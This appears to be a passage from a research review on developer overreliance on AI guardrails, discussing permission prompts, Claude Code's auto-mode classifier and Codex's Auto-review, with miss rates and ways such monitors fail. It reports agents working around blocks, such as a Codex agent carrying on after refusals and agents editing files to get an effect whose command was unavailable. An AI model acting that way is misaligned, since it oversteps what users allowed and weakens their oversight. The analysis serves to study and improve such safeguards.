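Other evidence suggests that some developers do a lot of checking. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use and surveyed people responsible for 86 such systems. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's outputs. About half used a language model to judge them, and 39% combined the two.

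A model that judges outputs is similar to a guardrail, although these teams were mostly judging quality, not safety. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review its work. In the arrangement the study describes, the judge gives each output a confidence score, and experts read the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The bank's integrator would need a random sample like this to find misses, because it includes cases that the tool did not flag.

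So developers don't always stop checking when they automate a judgement. But the teams in this study are probably better than average, because their agents had reached real users and many of the survey respondents came through the researchers' professional networks and events. The answers are also self-reported. Teams that build their own judge can make it return a score, which may not be possible with a guardrail they buy. The study didn't compare teams that had scores with teams that had only verdicts, so we can't tell whether the scores led teams to review.

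The same teams did much less formal testing. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions of a product. The teams explained that regulated industries such as insurance have little public data, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own. Some results also arrive late, so a team whose agent helps with insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. These reasons have little to do with interfaces, and a team without labelled examples may not test a guardrail any more if it displays a score instead of a verdict.

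A/B tests are also poorly suited to evaluating guardrails. Suppose the bank compares a strict threshold with a loose one and asks customers how satisfied they are. The loose one will probably score higher because it blocks fewer harmless questions, and the customers' answers won't reflect its extra misses. Even a careful experiment could therefore make a team more confident in the worse setting.

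Developers' priorities matter too. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top challenge, 38% chose core technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, teams said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. They limited potential damage by restricting what their agents could do, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. It may be reasonable for a team that has done this to leave a guardrail untested.

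### Treating a passed test as a guarantee

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so the sample is narrow as well as small.

These developers set limits before the agent began, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review, so they used shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers settle for "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

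A passed test, like a guardrail's "safe" verdict, is a yes-or-no answer that takes the place of someone's judgement, and neither covers problems outside its scope. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* lists, among other failures, code that passed its functional tests but still had security problems. A developer can sensibly rely on such tests to check that a payment form works, but relying on them to check that it doesn't leak card numbers is overreliance unless one of them tests for that.

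Some developers seem to know what automatic checks can and can't handle. In interviews for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), developers described adding automatic checks for duplicated code, misused dependencies and violations of their company's design rules. If the code breaks a rule, the software won't build, so nobody has to notice a warning. One developer deliberately kept a convention strict because enforcing it automatically "costs me nothing". Another said that automatic checks often can't assess context, design trade-offs or whether code will be easy to maintain, so people still had to review those themselves.

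These developers had an advantage over the bank's integrator because someone who wrote a rule against duplicated code knows what it covers. The integrator gets a category name such as "fraud" and has to find out from documentation or testing whether the guardrail covers forged payslips.

### More information, more trust

If interfaces that show little information were the main cause of overreliance, tools that show a lot should produce less of it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used interpretability tools, which chart how each piece of information affected a model's predictions. Data scientists use these tools partly to find faults before they deploy a model.

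The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and then built those problems into a test. They gave each of eleven others a dataset from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two interpretability tools with a tutorial. To create one of the problems, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. They then asked participants about the relationship between age and income.

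| Problem | Data scientists who identified it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on old data | 10 |
| Improvements to suggest from 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The first four rows are faults that the researchers planted in the data. The 11 participants had 44 chances between them to find one, and they took 11. They did far better on the last two rows, where the researchers' questions pointed to the problem. For example, the researchers asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now. The participants could evidently reason about a fault once someone had raised it, but they seldom raised one themselves from looking at the charts.

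The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists, and concluded from both parts of the study that people overtrust and misuse the tools. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart, or the tool's public availability, as a reason for trust. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced participants did this less. Kaur (2024) cites several studies of practitioners and ordinary users that also report misuse and overtrust.

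The 11 observed data scientists all had a tool, so we can't tell whether they would have found more faults without one. The choice of tool seemed to matter, as participants did better with one than with the other. But the two groups had only five and six people, and they used different kinds of models.

For the hypothesis about guardrails, the result supports the idea that presentation influences trained professionals, who are much closer to integrators than pilots are, but it weakens the idea that showing more information will fix overreliance. A guardrail's dashboard with a confidence score and a coloured bar for each category might reassure the bank's integrator in the same way, even if the scores are uninformative.

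### A box to tick

A tool may also change what developers think their job is. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) studied software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and offers ways to correct the differences. The researchers interviewed 30 people who build machine-learning models and gave them a model to develop. Eleven already knew one toolkit and nine knew another. The other ten did a task, took a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare their work before and after the tutorial.

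The toolkits made people more aware of fairness methods and more likely to use them, but had no apparent effect on whether people thought about harms that the toolkits don't measure, such as offensive categories in the data or a model that nobody should build. The toolkits could also encourage a checkbox culture, in which people apply a method without reflecting on its limits.

The equivalent at the bank would be an integrator who installs a content filter, sees that its categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and considers the safety work done. The filter would be better than nothing, but it wouldn't cover fraud, the bank's main risk. Even if the filter were perfectly calibrated and fully documented, the integrator would have stopped thinking about safety too early.

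Balayn and colleagues found that people using the same toolkit behaved differently depending on their training, their personal characteristics and, above all, the incentives in their organisation. A developer whose manager asks whether there is a guardrail has a reason to install one but little reason to measure how well it works. If the manager instead asks how many harmful messages the guardrail missed last month, the developer has a reason to measure its misses. The study was qualitative, and the before-and-after comparison seems to have involved only about ten people, so it can identify these influences but not measure their size.

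### Warnings about code

Static analysis tools scan code for faults without running it. They put developers in a position more like the operators', because the tools produce one warning after another and developers have to decide what to do about each. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues studied why developers don't make better use of these tools. According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), they found that developers misinterpret the warnings, lack the context to judge how serious a problem is, or have trouble fitting the tool into their work.

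All three complaints are about how a tool presents its results, so this is some of the better evidence that presentation matters to developers. But it mainly explains why people underuse a tool by ignoring or abandoning it. An integrator who raises a guardrail's threshold to stop complaints may still feel protected because the guardrail is in place, unlike a developer who gives up on a noisy scanner and knows the code is no longer being scanned.

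*From Preventive to Reactive* also describes CodeA11y, a coding assistant extension that encourages developers to make software usable by people with disabilities. Developers, especially novices, missed important problems when they had no explicit guidance. This suggests that a tool can prompt people to check what they would otherwise forget. Guardrail interfaces might similarly prompt developers to test, although it is easier to show developers an accessibility problem than a guardrail miss that nobody has found.

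### Confidence and secure code

A 2023 study by Perry and colleagues became a standard reference on overtrust. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), it found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but considered it more secure.

The assistants of that period were far weaker than today's, so the result provides little evidence of how secure AI-written code is now. But the gap between confidence and performance might last, and it matters for guardrails because a person who thinks their code is secure has no reason to test it.

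In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of people who used Google's Gemini, participants who reported earlier security experience tended to write less secure code than the others. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that people who are confident in their skills may pay less attention. If they are right, the overconfidence comes as much from the person as from the tool, and a better interface might not reduce it. However, the trend is based on self-reported experience and could have other causes.

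Participants in the Gemini study didn't trust Gemini blindly, and often mentioned errors in its security suggestions, including vulnerabilities it had introduced. Two said they trusted the more advanced version more because it was paid, but the study found no significant difference in trust between the paid and free versions overall.

Coding assistants also differ from guardrails in how visible their errors are. Someone who uses a coding assistant sees the code it produces and can notice that a suggestion is wrong, but an integrator has nothing to inspect when a guardrail misses a harmful message.

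### What carries over from operators

Alarm fatigue and deference to wrong flags occur only when a person sees the tool's verdicts, so they mainly affect the compliance reviewer. Reliance on silence applies much better to the integrator, since it requires only that the tool report no problems.

An integrator is likely to hear about few of a filter's errors, even when the filter is failing. Suppose the bank receives its 100,000 messages each month, and one in every hundred errors leads to a complaint or report. The 1,980 harmless messages that the filter blocks would produce about 20 complaints, and the 100 harmful messages that it misses would produce about one report. If an update made the filter miss 40% of harmful messages instead of 10%, the bank would hear about four misses a month on average, but the number would vary by chance. The bank would hear of two or fewer misses in about a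 quarter of months after the update, and of two or more in about a quarter of months before it. An integrator who receives two reports in a month can therefore infer very little about whether the filter has become worse.

Many of the students in the alarm experiments got better feedback than integrators do. Wiczorek's students learned after every trial whether they had been right, yet their reliance was still often far from ideal. Integrators get almost no feedback, so it would be surprising if they judged a filter's misses more accurately.

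A developer's mistake also repeats. Suppose a fraudster finds a phrase that scores just below the bank's threshold. If the filter gives the same input the same score each time, the phrase will work on every attempt until someone changes the system. A human reviewer who overlooked such a message 30% of the time would let five in a row through only about 0.2% of the time, if each decision were independent. Real reviewers' decisions aren't that independent, because someone fooled once may be fooled again, but reviewers do vary and can become suspicious.

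The same property makes a correction more valuable. An operator has to stay alert for as long as the machine is running, and neither practice nor instructions reliably keep people alert. An integrator can write down 500 harmful messages once, have a program run them through the filter every night, and receive an alert if the number of misses rises. This check doesn't depend on anyone staying vigilant, which is the strongest reason to expect developers to do better than operators. Dai and colleagues counted 95 projects with security or safety tests, so many developers do write tests of this general kind.

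Developers also have more time to think than the students, who had a few seconds for each container. An integrator can replay an old message, read the documentation or ask a colleague. When Manzey's students had another task, they skipped checks because they couldn't do both at once. An integrator's test competes instead with the next feature on the schedule, and managers have less reason to prioritize the test because a successful one changes nothing that customers can see.

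Even a developer who does test can stop too early, because a few successes feel conclusive. Suppose the bank's integrator tries ten harmful messages and the filter catches all ten. A filter that misses a quarter of such messages would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, and one that misses 10% would do so 35% of the time. If the filter caught 100 out of 100, the integrator could be fairly confident that it misses less than about 3% of messages of that kind. But people tend to make up obvious test messages, so that figure may not hold for subtler ones.

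A score or a yellow light can affect each decision an operator makes, but an integrator sees the guardrail's output mainly during set-up and then writes code based on that impression. If the way the output is presented causes integrators to overrely on guardrails, it probably does so mostly during set-up, which none of the alarm experiments were designed to study.

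## What happened when coding agents asked developers to approve each action?

Programmers who use coding agents resemble the operators in the alarm experiments more than integrators do, because they may see a permission request every few seconds. Anthropic has published how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve these requests, what rules they write to avoid them, and how 1,053 paid testers responded to a dangerous command. This is the most detailed evidence so far on how developers interact with an automated guardrail, but Anthropic was studying its own product.

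### Who decides in each mode

Suppose a programmer at the bank asks Claude Code to tidy up an old project. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. The programmer sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

An allow-rule stops the agent from asking about one type of command. A narrow rule might let it run a code formatter. A broad one such as `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any command that starts with "python", including a Python program that deletes the project. The programmer can also turn off every prompt with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using outside isolated environments.

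In auto mode, now the default, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the programmer. File reads, searches and edits to files inside the project need no approval. Anthropic exempts these edits because it expects developers to be able to review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the two-stage classifier, which reasons about an action only if its quick first stage flags it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence its decisions.

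When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the programmer gets manual approval prompts again. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow-rules, which would let commands skip the classifier. Rules that forbid an action still apply before the classifier checks it, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

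When a coding agent asks a programmer to approve a command manually, no guardrail has judged whether the command is dangerous. These prompts appear for almost every command, and the programmer has to decide which ones are dangerous. In auto mode, a classifier makes that decision, and the programmer mostly sees the commands it blocks. If the classifier allows a dangerous command, the programmer gets no warning.

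### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

The approval rate doesn't show whether developers catch dangerous commands. If a programmer answers 1,000 prompts, two of them for dangerous commands, and rejects 30, the approval rate is 97% whether or not the two dangerous commands are among the 30. A reviewer who rejected only the two dangerous commands would have a higher approval rate, 99.8%, despite making no mistakes.

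Automatic reviewers approve a larger share of actions than people do. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier let through 99.6% of ordinary actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review, a similar reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The rise in people's approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who rejected the most may have moved to auto mode.

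Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought constant approval defeated the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

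These volunteers were describing their own behavior, so the true level of care is probably lower. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group of 16 people, of whom only three said they read approval prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Some inattention may be selective. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer who approves file reads without much thought but checks deletions carefully could approve nearly everything and still be a good reviewer. Testing whether developers do this requires showing them a dangerous request.

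### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Programmers may read an agent's plans more carefully than its commands, but they would probably reject more plans even if they read both with equal care. A programmer may reject a sensible plan to ask for a different database or a smaller change, which is an ordinary part of planning. Rejecting a single command gives less control, because the agent may reach the same result another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

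A plan also describes what the agent intends to do, whereas many permission prompts show one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that the most common prompts in real products, which show a raw command on a single line, give the user the least information.

Developers can't always tell what a short command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 partly to weaknesses in user review. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to damage.

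*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that automatic reviewers can misjudge commands when they have no information about the commands' effects. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote files, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. A language model that was given the conversation but not the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The researchers then ran each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the workspace, and gave the model a short report of what had changed. With the report, the model blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and only 1.0% of the harmless ones.

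A programmer who sees only the command has no better basis for telling the twins apart. So some approvals that look careless may happen because the prompt leaves out information the programmer needs. The experiment didn't test people, so it can't show how many developers would read such a report.

### Rules that stop the questions

Many developers get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)` that allow nearly as much. If these two percentages are also shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

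Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used the full bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt turned off. Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command that began with "python".

A broad rule is stronger evidence than a high approval rate that developers have stopped checking, because no one sees the commands the rule covers. It doesn't prove overreliance, because developers may write such rules inside a container that holds nothing valuable, where the risk is much smaller than on a laptop that holds the bank's passwords. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions without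 prompts ran in such an environment.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's largest experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

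The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were blocked only by the testers or only by auto mode, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

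The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using them as a second check alongside the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with alarm fatigue. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. Unless the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, the prompts may not have caused the whole decline.

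The main weakness is that the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, so they had nothing of their own at risk. Approving without reading may therefore have been sensible. The same person might check a command much more carefully if it could damage a database they would have to repair. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

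The comparison also counts only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in these sessions, although the classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate in March suggests that it didn't outperform the testers by blocking everything.

An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these.

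The conditions were far easier than in a coding session. Participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which should have been refused, and each was a plain description that included the amount, data or recipient involved. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not make people stricter.

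Yan's results make it unlikely that 13.6% is a fixed limit on human attention. But to match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. Developers may well be more careful with their own code, but no measurement suggests that they are that much more careful.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, where people had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of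 auto-mode sessions.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 auto-mode ones. The manual sessions would include 63 cases of serious harm and the auto-mode sessions 72. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions even though it caused slightly more harm overall. The real numbers may be very different, but the percentages are compatible with this result.

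The two groups may also do different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams. If many developers do this, manual sessions include more of the work where mistakes are serious, so more serious harm would occur in them even if both checks were equally good.

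"Manually approved" may also include many actions that nobody approved. A developer in Manual mode with a `Bash(python:*)` rule is never asked to approve Python commands. If Anthropic counted such sessions as manual, the 6.3% reflects developers' permission settings as well as their judgment of each request. It would then be a fair measure of the product as people use it, but a poor measure of how well developers judge requests when they read the prompts.

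### Why 89% and 17% are different measurements

The classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study. In March, Anthropic had reported that it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The six-point difference is not good evidence that the classifier improved, because the two tests gave it different tasks and, with only 52 cases, the true miss rate in March could easily have been 11%.

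The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, but with overeager actions it is often hard to tell what the user agreed to. Suppose the bank's programmer says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes waiting for review), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated a remark like this as consent. When a vendor inserts a dangerous command into a user's session, the user is much less likely to have said anything that could be mistaken for consent.

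The cases also came from different sources. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People had therefore already caught some of them, so the set isn't a fair test of people against the classifier. Between March and August, Anthropic also gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

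Independent tests found much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that stated the user's goal clearly but left the action's target, extent or risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: data leaks made up for the test (1,000 cases) | 5.7% |
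| Anthropic: commands shown to testers (1,053 cases) | 11% |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions (52 cases) | 17% |
| Independent: vague requests, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Independent: vague requests, all actions | 81.0% |

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that were hard to judge. The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% on ordinary traffic. More than a third of all actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier didn't review. Agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the expected command was unavailable.

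Wu and colleagues also included auto mode in their comparison. On 682 tasks that invited harmful mistakes, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% of runs without approval. On the 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, and the runs without approval used different agent software, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic ships. But they suggest that a classifier limited to the text of a command adds little protection when the danger is outside that text.

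None of the independent tests of auto mode included people. A developer might notice that a vague request has led the agent to the wrong folder, or might approve the action as readily as the testers approved their dangerous command. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode improves on having no prompts but is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, it claimed that auto mode matches or beats manual review for the average user, but it still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

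### Codex's automatic reviewer

Codex relies more on a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands there without asking, but it must request approval to go outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this changes who reviews the requests without giving the agent more permissions.

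Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI estimates that, across its internal use, auto-review interrupts people about 200 times less often than manual mode.

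Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of invented examples of overeager behaviour. This is close to auto mode's 89% in the tester study, but the cases were different. OpenAI also did not show its cases to people, so there is no human result to compare with the 13.6%.

OpenAI measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had already approved. A high rate shows that it seldom blocks actions users allowed, but not whether users were right to allow them. If users had approved some dangerous commands without reading them, a reviewer that approved the same commands would score higher than one that rejected them.

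Neither company has tested its reviewer on the other's actions. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because, with its default sandbox, most of the harms in their tests would never have reached Auto-review. Auto-review does not check anything the agent does inside the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's classifier checks shell commands within the project folder and skips only file edits there.

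### Who reads the finished work?

Judging by Anthropic's figures, replacing the manual prompt with auto mode looks like a clear improvement. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. Even if developers missed only 40% of dangerous commands, as Yan's participants did on an easier task, a classifier that missed 17% would still do better. The classifier might do worse on requests as vague as those in Ji and colleagues' study.

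The prompts may also have helped developers follow what the agent was doing, which could help them later when they review the result. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. Another understood individual permission messages well but lost track of the agent's activity once the prompts were off. Without prompts, developers might review finished work less thoroughly because they know less about it, or more thoroughly because they have more time and are less tired.

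The published data don't show whether developers who use a classifier review an agent's work more or less carefully than those who answer prompts. Salerno and colleagues' survey did not compare the two groups. In that survey, 73.9% of practitioners said they manually review an agent's changes, 52.3% said they check the results at the end, and nearly a third said they pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable. One interviewee described generating code three hours before a deadline, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

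Salerno and colleagues also cite Gao and others, who found that pull requests written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people, and that developers merged them faster. These differences could reflect simpler changes as well as weaker review, and Gao and others did not compare permission modes.

Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. This is a reason for concern because, if their colleagues spent the same total time on review as before, each pull request would get 20% less of it. Vorwerck describes the Nuro engineer starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. Someone then has to review changes that nobody watched the agent make.

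Seeing auto mode block some actions may also make developers trust it when it allows others. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a denial, and an engineer there told Vorwerck that seeing auto mode block at the right moments gave the team confidence to move quickly. Well-judged blocks are evidence that the classifier raises few false alarms, but they don't show how many dangerous actions it allowed. An engineer who takes them as proof that it misses little is assuming that the actions it allowed were safe.

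A dangerous shell command does its damage before anyone reviews the finished work, so even excellent review can't replace the classifier for those commands. But auto mode lets edits inside the project through unchecked, on the assumption that a developer can inspect them later. If developers stop inspecting them, neither a person nor the classifier has checked the code.

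## How much do default settings and documentation change?

Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, so many developers have since used it without choosing it. Companies that sell content filters also preset them. A bank that keeps the presets accepts the vendor's judgment about which messages to block, and relies on the vendor's documentation to learn when that judgment doesn't suit a bank.

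### How strongly defaults steer people

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something, such as a pension plan, with people who had to opt out. On average, preselecting an option moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, preselection raised the share who took the option by 27 percentage points.

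The effect of preselecting an option varied a lot across the 58 datasets. People were significantly more likely to take the preselected option in 46 datasets and significantly less likely in two. The effect was not statistically significant in the other ten.

The true average may also be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 standard deviations. The plausible range was 0 to 0.43, and it was unclear whether there was any average effect.

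Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this correction assumes effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many studies in which nudges backfired went unpublished. Even on that assumption, nudges of all kinds that worked as intended had an average effect of 0.26. Both sides agree that effects differ greatly from study to study. So we can't use research on pensions and organ donation to estimate how many integrators keep a vendor's threshold, but it gives good reason to expect that some would have a different threshold if the vendor had preset a different one.

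Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked at when defaults work best. Two coders rated how much each default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the status quo, and how much effort it saved. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the effort they saved made no clear difference. The studies varied little in how much effort switching took, so effort may matter more than this result suggests.

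A preset threshold on a guardrail probably looks like a recommendation, especially to an integrator who knows little about content moderation and assumes that Microsoft knows more. Keeping the preset also saves effort. Changing it takes a few clicks, but finding a better threshold requires labelled messages and perhaps several days of work.

Time pressure may strengthen the effect of defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. In its own experiments, the paper found that defaults mattered more when people had to decide quickly and had little or no influence when they had longer. An integrator has days to choose a threshold, so the effect may be weaker than the averages suggest, but not if the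 integrator spends only thirty seconds on the settings screen.

### Programmers who were not asked for security

Password storage is a closer comparison to AI guardrails than choosing a pension is, because it is part of building software and is also a safeguard whose absence nobody notices in ordinary use. Instead of keeping passwords in readable form, a website should store a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the password. It should also mix in a random value called a salt, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. A site that does neither still works normally, but anyone who steals its database can read the passwords.

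For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers to write the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They asked about half of them to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Two earlier studies had given students a similar task in a laboratory. The table shows how many programmers used some form of hashing in their first submission. It leaves out one freelancer who suspected the job was a study.

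| | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Many students had said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. The freelancers thought they were working for one, but most of those who weren't asked to store the passwords securely still didn't.

The researchers then asked 18 freelancers who had stored readable passwords to fix the problem. Twelve switched to hashing, and the typical freelancer sent a new version in about three hours. One requested an extra €20 for the work. So most of this group could do the work but hadn't done it until someone asked. An integrator told to "add a content filter" may likewise do only that, but might well measure the filter's miss rate if asked to.

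Asking for security didn't guarantee good work. Of the 13 freelancers who hashed passwords because the job description asked for security, five used an outdated method without a salt and scored one point out of seven. Another six scored five or six points.

The software that programmers used had more influence on quality. In the student studies, half the participants worked with Spring, a toolkit with secure password storage built in. All but one of the Spring users who stored passwords securely scored six out of seven, while those without Spring scored from two to six. Every freelancer who used bcrypt, a popular hash function, got a salt automatically. Of the 17 who used simpler hash functions, only three added one.

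These built-in defaults worked only if a programmer decided to use them. Spring's secure storage was also available to students who weren't asked for security, but none of them used it. Likewise, a well-chosen threshold in OpenAI's moderation service protects nobody if the developer never sends messages to the service. Microsoft's filter, by contrast, runs on Azure OpenAI models unless the customer changes it.

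Naiakshina and colleagues also give a reason to distrust surveys on this subject. Thirty freelancers said afterwards that they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. A survey of whether integrators test their guardrails would probably also overstate how many do.

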